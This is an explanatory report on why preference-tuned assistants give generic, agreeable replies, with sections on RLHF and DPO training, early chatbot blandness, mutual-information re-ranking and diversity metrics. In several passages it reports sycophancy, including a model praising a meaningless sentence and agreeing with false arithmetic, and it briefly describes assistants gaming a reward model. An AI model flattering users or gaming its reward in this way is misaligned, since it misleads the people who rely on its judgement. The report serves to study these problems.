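# Generic and agreeable replies in preference-tuned AI assistants

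## How assistants are trained and what makes a reply generic

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, which are programs that write text one small piece at a time. Their developers have trained them further to answer messages helpfully. Part of this training uses judgements by people or other models about which of two replies is better. Users often complain that the assistants are bland and approving, and that they answer a question about closing a shop much as they answer one about changing careers, by calling it a great question and saying there are many factors to consider. An undated web note, *Generative AI mode collapse*, attributes a broader sameness of style, "ChatGPTese", to preference training.

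The complaint that assistants are generic and agreeable covers three different problems. An assistant might give everyone the same answer, give the same person the same answer on every attempt, or agree too much. Each problem can occur without the others, and each may have its own cause in training.

### From predicting text to answering messages

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens in turn. Training on a huge body of text, mostly from the web, adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) so that it assigns higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. The result is called a base model.

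A base model continues text rather than answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built by training the base model further, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

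Post-training is all training after the base model, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example exchanges, use special tokens to separate the user's words from the assistant's, and continue next-token training on them, usually counting only errors in the assistant's part. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, used roughly 10,000 examples. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models.

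SFT shows the model one reply and makes that reply more likely, but it can't express that one acceptable reply is better than another. Preference tuning adds this comparison. In an early, well-documented case, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed hired labellers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. They released 64,832 comparisons. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so even careful judges disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs.

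The next step turns these choices into a score. Stiennon and colleagues took their supervised model, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to predict the labellers' choices. This is the reward model. If r(A) and r(B) are its scores for two replies to the same message, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one reply to another depends only on the gap between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, and the higher-scoring reply has a 73% chance with a gap of one point and an 88% chance with a gap of two. The reward model reads the message along with the reply, so its design allows it to reward replies that fit the message closely. Whether it does depends on which replies the raters chose.

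In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant then writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores each finished reply, and a learning algorithm changes the parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. The danger is that the reward model only approximates the raters. Push hard enough on its score and the assistant will find text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a cost for moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT model the process started from. With π for the model in training and π₀ for the reference model, the quantity to maximise for message x and reply y becomes

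r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

The average of the second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. β sets the penalty's weight. At β = 0.05, a reply that has become a hundred times more likely than it was under the reference model loses about 0.23 points of reward. Stiennon and colleagues included the term to keep the text close to what the reward model saw in training, and to deter the assistant from "collapsing to a single mode", or concentrating on one kind of answer when many would do.

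Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the assistant directly on the pairs so that the chosen reply gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both changes measured against the reference model. Lambert describes it as simpler and cheaper than RLHF, though slightly behind in quality in several comparisons. He also notes that in most popular datasets for this kind of training, a strong language model now chooses the preferred reply, rather than a person.

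Current practice is messier than the three-stage recipe. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code, and some train specialised models and distil them into one. Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, combines nine such specialists. Preference tuning is still the stage that most directly shapes an assistant's manner. Lambert gives the example of a person panicking about a presentation the next day. An assistant could bluntly tell them to practise and stop overthinking it, or it could respond more warmly, first saying that the situation is stressful and the reaction normal, then suggesting a single practice run and some rest.

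A trained assistant normally picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. The software divides the model's raw scores for the candidate tokens by a number T before converting them to probabilities. If one word is three times as likely as its only rival at T = 1, the split is 75 to 25. It becomes 90 to 10 at T = 0.5 and about 63 to 37 at T = 2. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) observed that low temperatures made Meena, a Google chatbot trained only to predict the next token, favour common words, which are safer and less specific. High temperatures produced more rare words, such as the names of relevant people and places, but also more mistakes.

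### The substitution test

A generic reply is one that would fit many different messages about equally well. A simple test is to put the reply under a different message and see whether it still fits.

Adiwardana and colleagues told their human judges to mark a reply as not specific if it could serve in dozens of contexts, such as "That's nice" in answer to "I love tennis". An answer that mentions Roger Federer counts as specific. To show why they needed this criterion, the team built GenericBot, which replies "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. Judges rated none of its replies specific but 70% of them sensible, which beat the 62% scored by DialoGPT, a neural chatbot.

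The test also works on a large scale. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 comment on 3,096 papers from *Nature*-family journals and found that 30.85% of its points matched those of an individual human reviewer. Then they shuffled the comments, so that each paper received feedback written for another paper in the same journal and category, and the overlap fell to 0.43%. For papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, it fell from 39.23% to 3.91%. The overlap would have changed little if the comments had been interchangeable.

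This is good evidence that GPT-4 did not merely produce stock advice, but the method counts only points that a human reviewer also made, so it misses stock comments that no human raised. The larger overlap that remained at ICLR after the shuffle probably comes from advice that suits many machine-learning papers. GPT-4's reviews included requests for experiments on more datasets about twice as often as the human reviews did.

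The result of a substitution test depends on which messages are substituted. Liang and colleagues made their test strict by swapping only within a single journal and category, because almost any comment on a chemistry paper would look specific when compared against a paper on elections. Specificity, meaning how much a reply depends on the particular message it answers, is therefore a matter of degree.

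### Output diversity and agreement

Output diversity is how much a model's replies to the same prompt differ when someone samples it repeatedly. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured it by drawing 16 replies to each of 500 inputs. They also measured across-input diversity, which is how much the replies to different inputs differ, using one reply per input. A low figure there suggests that the model writes similar text whatever people ask, but a high figure does not show that the replies are specific, because a model could answer 500 questions with 500 rewordings of the same empty remark.

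In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) use the concept of functional diversity, which is whether a user would see two replies as meaningfully different for the task at hand. When they asked several assistants for a metaphor involving time, the assistants kept comparing it to a river. Rewording that comparison changes the vocabulary but adds little functional diversity.

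Agreement is the extent to which a reply endorses what the user claims, believes or plans. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates genuine agreement, where the model echoes a true claim, from sycophantic agreement, where it echoes a false one, such as a user's belief that 18 − 12 = 5. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) define praise as a positive evaluation of the user's qualities, performance or work, and point out that a model can praise someone lavishly while disagreeing, or agree without any praise.

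### A baker's question

Suppose a baker writes, "My Monday takings are about a third of Saturday's. I'm thinking of closing on Mondays. What do you think?" Here are four possible responses.

(a) "What a thoughtful question! It's great that you're looking at this so carefully. There are many factors to consider, and the right choice will depend on your goals."

(b) "Do Monday's takings cover that day's wages and ingredients? And would your Monday customers come on Tuesday instead, or go elsewhere?"

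(c) "Absolutely, close on Mondays! If you only make a third of what you make on Saturday, the day isn't worth your time. Trust your numbers."

(d) The same model generated ten versions of (a), each worded differently. In one, it praises the baker's "careful approach" and mentions "several angles", and in another it calls the question "such a smart thing to ask" and answers that "it really depends".

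The "many factors" reply is generic because it would fit perfectly under a message from a nurse who is wondering whether to go back to university. It contains two compliments but no agreement, since it takes no position on Mondays. Someone who tested the assistant only for excessive agreement would find nothing wrong with the reply.

The reply with questions about wages and Tuesday customers would make no sense to the nurse. A florist with a slow Wednesday could use it after changing the days, so it is not unique to this baker, but it is far more specific than the compliments. Its questions also cover the facts the decision depends on, which the comparison with Saturday does not provide. If Monday brings in 500 pounds, ingredients cost 150 and wages 200, opening leaves 150 towards the rent, which the baker owes either way. If half of Monday's sales move to Tuesday, when staff are already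 there, closing leaves 175 (250 in takings less 75 for ingredients) and the baker is slightly better off. If only a quarter move, closing leaves about 88 and the baker is worse off.

The emphatic "close on Mondays" is based entirely on that comparison. It is specific, because it uses the baker's own figure and would make no sense to the nurse. It is also the most agreeable of the four, and quite possibly wrong. In a real test, Vennemeyer and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", and the model praised the tension between "jumble" and "balance", flattery tailored to the user's exact words. Efforts to reduce generic replies could leave such flattery in place or even increase it.

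A program that counts shared words would rate the ten rewordings as varied, even though they are all generic enough for the nurse to use. Conversely, a model that asks about wages and Tuesday customers on all ten attempts has almost no output diversity, but this is not a problem for the baker, who reads only one reply.

### When a generic reply is the right one

Generic replies are not always bad. "Hello" calls for a greeting and perhaps an offer of help, and a highly specific answer would be odd. "I'm so sorry for your loss" suits any message about a death, and people write it for that reason. The next sentence can still respond to something the bereaved person wrote, so a reply can be part generic and part specific. In the warm answer to the nervous presenter, the opening about stress would also suit an exam or a divorce, while the practice run is specific to the presentation. *Gotta Catch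 them all* (2026) makes the related point that politeness can look like sycophancy and still do good, so treating the two as the same risks removing useful social behaviour.

Replies to questions with one correct answer are harder to judge. Someone who asks for the largest Spanish-speaking country should get the same country every time, and Jain and colleagues classify such tasks as calling for no functional diversity. They classify requests for advice, like the baker's, as calling for different views. Yet a correct answer need not be generic, since "Mexico" would be useless as a reply to most other messages. "Yes" is the right reply when someone asks whether 196 is divisible by 4, but it would also fit thousands of other questions. A model that works out the answer and a model that says yes to everybody produce identical text here, so a tester can distinguish them only by asking a question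 whose answer is no.

People often give generic replies too. In the Meena study, judges marked human replies as specific 69% of the time on fixed prompts and 75% in free conversation. Adiwardana and colleagues attributed the generic replies to a temporary lack of ideas, interest or knowledge. A fair standard for assistants therefore has to allow some generic replies.

The complaint about assistants therefore breaks up into questions that need separate evidence. Chatbots gave bland replies before anyone tuned them on preferences, so how much of the problem is new? Does post-training narrow what a model writes, and if so, is the cause the training objective, the raters' taste or the examples? Do vague and agreeable replies win comparisons because people like them, or because they are hard to fault? It is also unclear what we can infer about the model from reply (a), since it may have processed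 the baker's figures and produced the compliments anyway. Evaluators typically compare two replies to one message and never see one reply under twenty messages, so do they notice generic replies at all? Any remedy also has to change the right property. A higher temperature could turn reply (a) into the ten rewordings in (d) without telling the baker anything more about Mondays.

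## Bland replies in dialogue systems before preference tuning

Bland replies go back to some of the first neural chatbots. In *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*, Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained neural networks on Twitter conversations to pick out good replies, and believed they were the first to use such networks for open-ended conversation. They noted that their system's output tended to be "generic or commonplace". When a user mentioned enjoying the summer and asked what the other person was up to, it answered, "that's good! nothing much just listening to music and you?" Its longer replies were often incoherent, so stock phrases at least gave it fewer chances to go wrong. For example, its reply to a message about the weather being too hot for walking ended "if you have frozen yogurt to you".

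### "I don't know"

The standard example of the problem comes from Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. They used a sequence-to-sequence model, in which one neural network turns the message into a list of numbers and a second network writes a reply from those numbers, one token at a time. They trained it on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles, treating each line as a reply to what came before. They generated candidate replies with beam search, which extends many partial replies at once and keeps only the most probable (here 200) at each step. These are some of the candidates, with their scores.

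| Message | Candidate reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| What is your name? | I don't know. | −0.91 |
| | Oh, my god! | −0.97 |
| | My name is Robert. | −1.55 |
| How old are you? | I don't know. | −0.79 |
| | I'm fine. | −1.06 |
| | Twenty-five. | −1.64 |

The score is the average log-probability per token, so a score closer to zero means a more probable reply. A score of −0.79 corresponds to a typical probability of about 45% per token, and −1.64 to about 19%. The model could produce a sensible age, but it ranked that answer below "I'm fine", which doesn't answer the question.

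Only 0.45% of the subtitle sentences contained "I don't know". But when Li and colleagues tested the model on film scripts, four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its replies.

Part of the jump comes from searching for the single most probable reply. Suppose 2% of people would answer some message with "I don't know", and the other 98% would give thousands of different specific answers, none of them given by more than 1% of people. A model that had learned these proportions perfectly and sampled replies from them would say "I don't know" 2% of the time. If it always returned the most probable reply, it would say "I don't know" every time.

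Researchers disagreed about the cause. Li and colleagues blamed the objective, which favours the likeliest reply given the message but doesn't measure how well the message can be inferred from the reply. If they were right, re-ranking a model's candidate replies should improve its output without retraining. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, blamed the fact that one message has many acceptable replies. On their account, a translation model should also turn bland if the source and target sentences in its training data no longer match. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, argued that training leads a model to favour common words and neglect the query, so changing the training should work better than re-ranking replies afterwards.

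### Scoring replies by mutual information

Li and colleagues replaced likelihood with mutual information, which measures how far two things depend on each other. For a message S and a reply T it is

log [p(S, T) / (p(S) p(T))] = log p(T | S) − log p(T).

Here p(T | S) is the probability of the reply after this message, and p(T) is its probability when the message is unknown. The formula is close to the substitution test in numerical form. If a reply is equally likely under every message, the two probabilities are the same and the score is zero. Li and colleagues added a weight λ to control how heavily common replies lose out, and chose the reply with the highest value of

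log p(T | S) − λ log p(T).

The second form follows from Bayes' theorem, which gives log p(T) = log p(T | S) + log p(S) − log p(S | T). Substituting this into the score leaves a log p(S) term that is the same for every candidate, because they all answer the same message. It can't affect the ranking, so the quantity to maximise is

λ log p(S | T) + (1 − λ) log p(T | S).

This is a weighted sum of how well the reply predicts the message and how well the message predicts the reply.

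Some invented probabilities show how "I don't know" loses its lead when the message is "How old are you?" and λ is 0.5.

| Candidate reply | Probability after this message | Probability across all messages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know. | 0.04 | 0.02 | −1.26 |
| Twenty-five. | 0.01 | 0.0005 | −0.80 |
| Twenty-five old. | 0.0005 | 0.000001 | −0.69 |

"I don't know" is four times as likely as "Twenty-five" as a reply to "How old are you?", so it ranks first on likelihood alone. But it is only twice as likely after this question as it is in general, while "Twenty-five" is twenty times as likely, so "Twenty-five" scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.38. The second form gives the same ranking. If one message in a thousand is "How old are you?", then p(S | T), the probability of the message given the reply, is 0.002 for "I don't know" and 0.02 for "Twenty-five". The scores become −4.72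 and −4.26, with the same gap as in the first form.

The garbled "Twenty-five old" scores higher than both, because almost nobody says it in any other context. Li and colleagues ran into this problem in practice, since penalizing common sentences also penalizes fluent ones. They therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words of a reply, because those words largely determine the rest of the sentence and the ungrammatical stretches tended to come later.

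For the second form, they trained a reverse model that predicts messages from replies. It can score only finished replies, so they generated a long list of candidates in the ordinary way and then re-ranked them. This mostly kept out garbled sentences, but re-ranking can't help if every candidate is dull.

The systems were compared on BLEU, which measures how much their words and short phrases overlap with replies written by people, and on the number of distinct word pairs divided by the total number of words generated.

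| Test data | System | BLEU | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Ordinary likelihood | 4.31 | 0.107 |
| | Penalty on common replies | 4.86 | 0.175 |
| | Re-ranking with the reverse model | 5.22 | 0.270 |
| | Older phrase-based system | 3.60 | 0.351 |
| Film dialogue | Ordinary likelihood | 1.28 | 0.0136 |
| | Penalty on common replies | 1.74 | 0.066 |
| | Re-ranking with the reverse model | 1.44 | 0.0303 |

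Both methods made the replies more varied and brought them closer to what people had written. Re-ranking did less for film dialogue, probably because its candidate lists were so conservative to begin with. (The paper prints that BLEU gain as 28.2%, but its own scores give 12.5%.)

Crowdworkers then compared pairs of replies to 1,000 Twitter messages. They preferred the re-ranked replies to the ordinary ones by an average margin of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14), and to those of the older phrase-based system by 0.29, even though that system's vocabulary was more varied. However, Li and colleagues had told the crowdworkers to prefer the more specific reply, so the result shows that re-ranking made replies more specific, but not whether people would have preferred them without that instruction.

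The experiment supports part of the objective explanation. The trained model could already generate better replies, and ranking the replies differently brought some of them to the top. Li and colleagues presented their method as a way to promote diversity, but Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020) pointed out in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* that the reverse model rewards relevance, because it scores how predictable the message is from the reply. In this report's terms, it targets specificity, and the extra variety across messages is a by-product.

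### Many acceptable replies

Translation models of the same design did not have this problem. Wei and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the data, since a German translation has to match its English sentence, whereas the answer to "What are you going to do?" could be about lunch, a film or sleep. To test this, they shuffled the German side of a quarter, half, three quarters or all of 5.8 million English–German sentence pairs, keeping the model and its settings the same.

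Without shuffling, the translations were 98.9% as long as the human references. With three quarters of the pairs shuffled, they were 92.6% as long, and with all of them shuffled, 74%. Shuffling also led the model to use more common words and a narrower vocabulary. A dialogue model of the same design, trained on film conversations, wrote replies 81.3% as long as the human ones. On both vocabulary measures, the translation model with three quarters of its pairs shuffled fell about as far short of human text as the dialogue model did.

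This is good evidence that a weak link between input and output is enough to make a model bland. It is weaker evidence about acceptable replies, because a shuffled German sentence is a wrong translation. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could not reproduce the dialogue setting exactly. Noise may well have mattered in the subtitle data too. The files did not mark who was speaking, so Li and colleagues had to treat consecutive lines as a conversation even when they came from different scenes, which meant some of their training pairs were in effect already shuffled.

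### Common words and neglected queries

Wu and colleagues tried to show mathematically how many replies to one query lead to common words. They split the probability of a reply into choosing its words and putting them in order:

log p(T | S) = log p(words of T | S) + log p(T | words of T, S).

In an example from Wu and colleagues, replies to the query "I would add Metropolis to the list" range from "I love this film so much" to a question about whether *Metropolis* is based on a book. Words such as "I" and "film" recur across the replies, while "director" and "background" appear once. A model trained on all of them does best by giving each word a probability in line with its frequency, which favours the common words. The more replies a query has, the less probability each can receive. In their derivation, the query nearly drops out of the term for word order, so the model mostly learns to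 arrange the chosen words grammatically.

The derivation depends on strong simplifications. It treats the words of a reply as independent of one another once the query is known, and it assumes that stock replies take almost all the probability whenever the chosen words would allow one. The prediction that training is the place to intervene can be tested without accepting any of this. Wu and colleagues added a penalty to the usual training loss, making it

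−log p(T | S) + w × max{0, log p(T⁻ | S) − log p(T | S) + m},

where T⁻ is a reply drawn at random from the training data, w is the weight of the penalty and m is a margin. The penalty disappears once the log-probability of the real reply exceeds that of the random one by m. Stock replies are common, so they turn up often as the random reply and training pushes them down. Preference tuning later used a similar comparison between a better and a worse reply.

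The models were trained on about six million message–reply pairs from Douban, a Chinese social network, and three annotators labeled each model's replies to 100 queries.

| System | Relevant and informative | Acceptable, including stock replies | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.0% | 20.5% | 52.5% |
| With mutual-information re-ranking | 28.2% | 19.9% | 51.9% |
| With the training penalty | 36.4% | 15.4% | 48.2% |
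| With both | 33.9% | 18.8% | 47.4% |

The training penalty raised the share of informative replies by over nine percentage points, while re-ranking raised it by about one, as Wu and colleagues had predicted. But the penalty would make common replies less likely regardless of why they were common, so its success does not confirm their mathematical explanation. Nearly half the replies were still unusable, which suggests that the model had problems other than blandness.

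Khayrallah and Sedoc found a more mundane cause in researchers' poor tuning of their models. They trained chatbots on about 80,000 turns of everyday English conversation and checked how often a model scored "I don't know" above the reply it had been trained on. With reasonable default settings, this happened 71.5% of the time. They then used a filter from earlier work to remove messages paired with many different replies and replies paired with many different messages. If ambiguity were the whole cause, this should have solved the problem, but the figure fell only to 62.1%. A thorough search over settings such as vocabulary size and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) brought it below 5% on the unfiltered data.

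The drop is large, but it concerns replies the model had already seen, and ranking "I don't know" lower hardly changed what people thought of the output. Ratings of interestingness rose from 2.6 to 2.7 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for human replies, and side-by-side comparisons showed no clear preference for the tuned model.

### Asking people about specificity

Khayrallah and Sedoc described "I don't know" as a breach of the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, one of the principles he thought cooperative speakers follow. *A Formalism and an Algorithm for Computing Pragmatic Inferences and Detecting Infelicities* states the maxim in two parts. A speaker should be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more informative. The early chatbots mostly broke the first part by saying too little. A modern assistant can also break the second, for example by giving the baker who asked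 about Mondays a long list of considerations, most of which don't help with the decision.

In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues adjusted how specific a chatbot's replies were and asked people what they thought of them. They used word rarity as a stand-in for specificity. If R is the number of replies in the dataset and c of them contain a word, its rarity is log(R / c), rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They raised or lowered the chance of rare words as the model wrote. When someone said they were studying law, the unadjusted model replied, "That sounds like a lot of fun!" A moderate push towards rare words added "How long have you been studying?" A stronger push produced "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", which is full of unusual words but has little to do with law.

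Over 100 crowdworkers talked to each of 28 versions of the chatbot. Engagement was highest for the version that was about as specific as the people in the training data. The crowdworkers found this version more interesting and a better listener than one that only avoided repetition, but also less fluent and less sensible.

See and colleagues also tried to make replies more relevant to the user's last message. In their own check of 100 examples, one setting ignored the user less often, but the crowdworkers rated it a slightly worse listener, and its score for making sense fell from 3.70 to 3.41 out of 4. See and colleagues suspected that crowdworkers judged slightly nonsensical replies more harshly than the researchers did, and generic, unrelated ones more leniently. If so, a system trained on such ratings would learn to give safe, generic replies, and the same concern applies equally to preference-tuned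 assistants.

Google's Meena team made a similar point about sensibleness. A reply fails to make sense mainly when it is wrong, contradictory or out of place, and a reply as empty as "I don't know" is rarely any of these. GenericBot's stock replies therefore beat DialoGPT's on sensibleness. When Adiwardana and colleagues averaged sensibleness with specificity, DialoGPT scored 51% and GenericBot 35%. Their judges considered specificity only for replies they had already found sensible, so a chatbot couldn't raise its score with rare but irrelevant words. Specificity was harder to judge, with crowdworkers agreeing about it 66% of the time, compared with 76% for sensibleness.

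In the same study, XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot reportedly built to keep users engaged over the long term, struck volunteers as empathetic and full of personality, yet judges marked only 17% of its replies as specific. Most of the volunteers shared one account, which confused the profile XiaoIce keeps of each user and may have put it at a disadvantage. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot could be warm and generic without the kind of preference tuning that assistants now receive.

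Results from Meena complicate the argument that the likelihood objective makes replies bland. Adiwardana and colleagues trained Meena only to predict the next token, and the versions that predicted text better also gave more specific replies. Differences in how well they predicted text accounted for 94% of the variation in specificity on fixed prompts. The method of choosing replies also mattered. Asked "Why do you like the ocean?", Meena with beam search produced variations on "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." When the team instead sampled candidates at random, one was about snorkelling, moving to Hawaii and studying marine biology. The full procedure sampled 20 candidates this way and kept the most probable.

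So a likelihood-trained model could be specific if it fitted its data well and did not search exhaustively for the safest sentence. Filtering the training data may also have helped, because the team had removed any message that appeared more than 100 times, which probably took out most copies of "I don't know". All the versions were trained on the same data, so the filter can't explain why the versions that predicted better were also more specific, but it may have made all of them more specific. Today's assistants also normally sample their replies, which is probably one reason the literal "I don't know" is no longer the typical complaint.

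### From ratings to training

A chatbot can pass the specificity question by repeating the user's own words. In *LaMDA*, the paper on Google's next chatbot, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) counted "Me too" as not specific in answer to "I love Eurovision", but counted "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" as specific. In their other example, someone asks how to throw a ball and is told to pick it up and then throw it, which is sensible and specific but useless. They added a third rating, interestingness, for replies that would catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity, or that were unexpected, witty or insightful.

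They also used the ratings to change the chatbot's behaviour. Crowdworkers labelled replies in 6,400 conversations, and the team trained LaMDA to predict those labels. When it answered a user, it generated several candidates, discarded any that seemed unsafe and chose the one with the highest value of

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

where each P is the predicted chance that raters would give the reply that label. The weighting still favours caution. A candidate that is ten percentage points less likely to seem sensible has to gain thirty points on the other two measures combined to make up for it. The team also used the predicted ratings to select 800,000 turns from 2.5 million turns of conversation, and trained LaMDA further on those.

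LaMDA used human judgements to train a learned score, then used that score to select replies. This raised its ratings for sensibleness, specificity and interestingness at every model size. LaMDA beat the crowdworkers' own replies on interestingness, though Thoppilan and colleagues warned that the workers had little incentive to be interesting. The method is an early relative of preference tuning, but LaMDA's raters had to consider specificity separately, whereas a rater who only picks the better of two replies may give it any weight or none.

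*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) examined specificity in models closer to today's assistants. People chatted with Davinci, OpenAI's GPT-3 base model, and with TextDavinci, a version trained further to follow instructions, and marked any replies that "could have been used in many different situations". TextDavinci scored higher on fluency, sensibleness, humanness and interestingness, but Davinci's replies were the most specific to what users had said. Users were about equally inclined to keep talking to either. The results are tentative because only three people talked to each model in each scenario, but training that makes a model more pleasant and coherent may also make its replies less specific.

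## How diversity and specificity are measured

Li and colleagues counted distinct word pairs to see whether their chatbot had become less repetitive, and See and colleagues used word rarity as a proxy for specificity. Researchers now have many more measures, and two of them can rank the same replies in opposite orders. These invented answers to the baker who is thinking of closing on Mondays show how this can happen.

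| Compliments | Tuesday questions |
|---|---|
| Great question! There are many factors to consider. | Would your Monday takings move to Tuesday? |
| Love this! It really depends on your goals. | Would your Monday takings shift to Tuesday? |
| What a careful approach. Weigh each angle first. | Would your Monday takings switch to Tuesday? |

Replies can be diverse without being specific. The compliments share no words, yet any of them would suit the nurse who is wondering about university. Specific replies can also be nearly identical, as with the Tuesday questions, which differ by one verb and would all confuse her.

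Stasaski and Hearst (2022) point out in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* that researchers use the same formulas to measure diversity across several replies to one message, as in the table, and across single replies to many messages. Kirk and colleagues measured the two kinds separately. A published figure is hard to interpret without knowing which kind it measures.

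### Counting words

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of replies, divided by the total number of words. Many later papers divide by the total number of sequences instead. The compliments contain 24 words, all different, so their distinct-1 is 24/24 = 1, the highest possible score. The Tuesday questions contain 21 words, 9 of them different, so their distinct-1 is 9/21 = 0.43. The compliments therefore score far higher than the questions, although all three compliments mean the same thing.

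It also penalises length. Every extra word adds to the total, but it adds to the distinct count only if it is new, so the score tends to fall as replies get longer. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, note that psychologists had already met this problem when they used the same ratio to study children's speech in the 1940s. Their correction, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), divides the number of distinct words by the number that would turn up by chance:

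EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]).

Here N is the number of distinct words, C is the total number of words and V is the size of the vocabulary. If someone drew C words at random, with every word equally likely, the chance of never drawing a particular word would be ((V − 1)/V)^C. The denominator is therefore the expected number of distinct words in such a draw.

EAD's correction assumes that every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, but real text repeats words like "the" and "you" constantly. This assumption makes the correction weak for small sets of replies. With the vocabulary of 30,522 tokens that Liu and colleagues used, sixteen replies of 300 tokens each should contain about 4,440 different tokens out of 4,800, so EAD is only 8% higher than distinct-1. The correction matters much more over a whole test set. On about 5,800 short replies from each of two dialogue systems, distinct-1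 was 2.35% for both, but EAD was 5.23% for the system with longer replies and 4.80% for the other. Crowdworkers also rated the longer replies as more diverse.

Across ten such systems, EAD matched the crowdworkers' ranking better than distinct-1 did. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on everyday conversations but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on film subtitles. Ten systems are too few to confirm that EAD is the better match. On Twitter data, Liu and colleagues found that EAD still fell as texts got longer.

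Self-BLEU uses BLEU, the measure of overlapping words and phrases that Li and colleagues used to compare a chatbot's replies with human ones. Here the other replies in the set take the place of the human ones:

self-BLEU = average over all replies of BLEU(reply, all the other replies).

A high self-BLEU score means low diversity. The compliments share no words, so they score 0 and again look perfectly diverse. The result also depends on the length of the phrases compared. *Texygen* (2018), the benchmark that introduced self-BLEU, reports scores for two text generators, SeqGAN and TextGAN. SeqGAN looks slightly more repetitive than TextGAN when the phrases have up to two words (0.950 against 0.942), but far less repetitive when they have up to five (0.489 against 0.746).

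The number of replies also affects the score, because each additional reply offers more phrases to match. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) reports that it is unclear how many sentences were used for the *Texygen* scores, and uses 1,000 for its own. This requires comparing each sentence with 999 others, and *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) calls the measure intractable for large collections.

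### Comparing meanings

To get past wording, researchers turn each reply into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a trained model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity then compares two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Mean pairwise distance is the most common diversity measure of this kind:

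D = 1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs of replies.

A good embedding model should place the three compliments close together, so D would be low even though distinct-1 is at its maximum. The two kinds of measure also diverge in practice. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that vocabulary could become more varied during post-training even as meanings converged.

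However, very different sets of replies can have the same average distance. Suppose an assistant answers the baker ten times. Nine replies are identical and the tenth makes an unrelated suggestion. Of the 45 pairs, 9 have a distance of 1 and the rest have a distance of 0, so D is 9/45 = 0.2. Now suppose all ten replies are mild rewordings of one another, with a similarity of 0.8 for every pair. D is again 0.2, but only the first set includes a second option for the baker.

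The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, expresses diversity as an effective number of different replies. It takes the table of cosine similarities between all the replies, divides it by the number of replies and finds the table's eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. These add up to 1 and describe how the replies spread over independent directions of meaning. The score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

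Ten identical replies give a single nonzero eigenvalue of 1 and a score of 1. Ten completely unrelated replies score 10, and ten replies split evenly between two unrelated answers score 2. These scores are easier to interpret than a distance of 0.2.

The Vendi score can still mislead by rating many tiny differences above one real alternative. The set of nine identical replies and one different reply has eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, and scores 1.38. The set of ten mild rewordings has one eigenvalue of 0.82 and nine of 0.02, and scores 2.38. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers versions that give more or less weight to rare items, and recommends one for measuring diversity and another for detecting duplicates. Karouzos and colleagues warn that agreement between the Vendi score and mean pairwise distance is not independent confirmation, since both usually start from the same embeddings.

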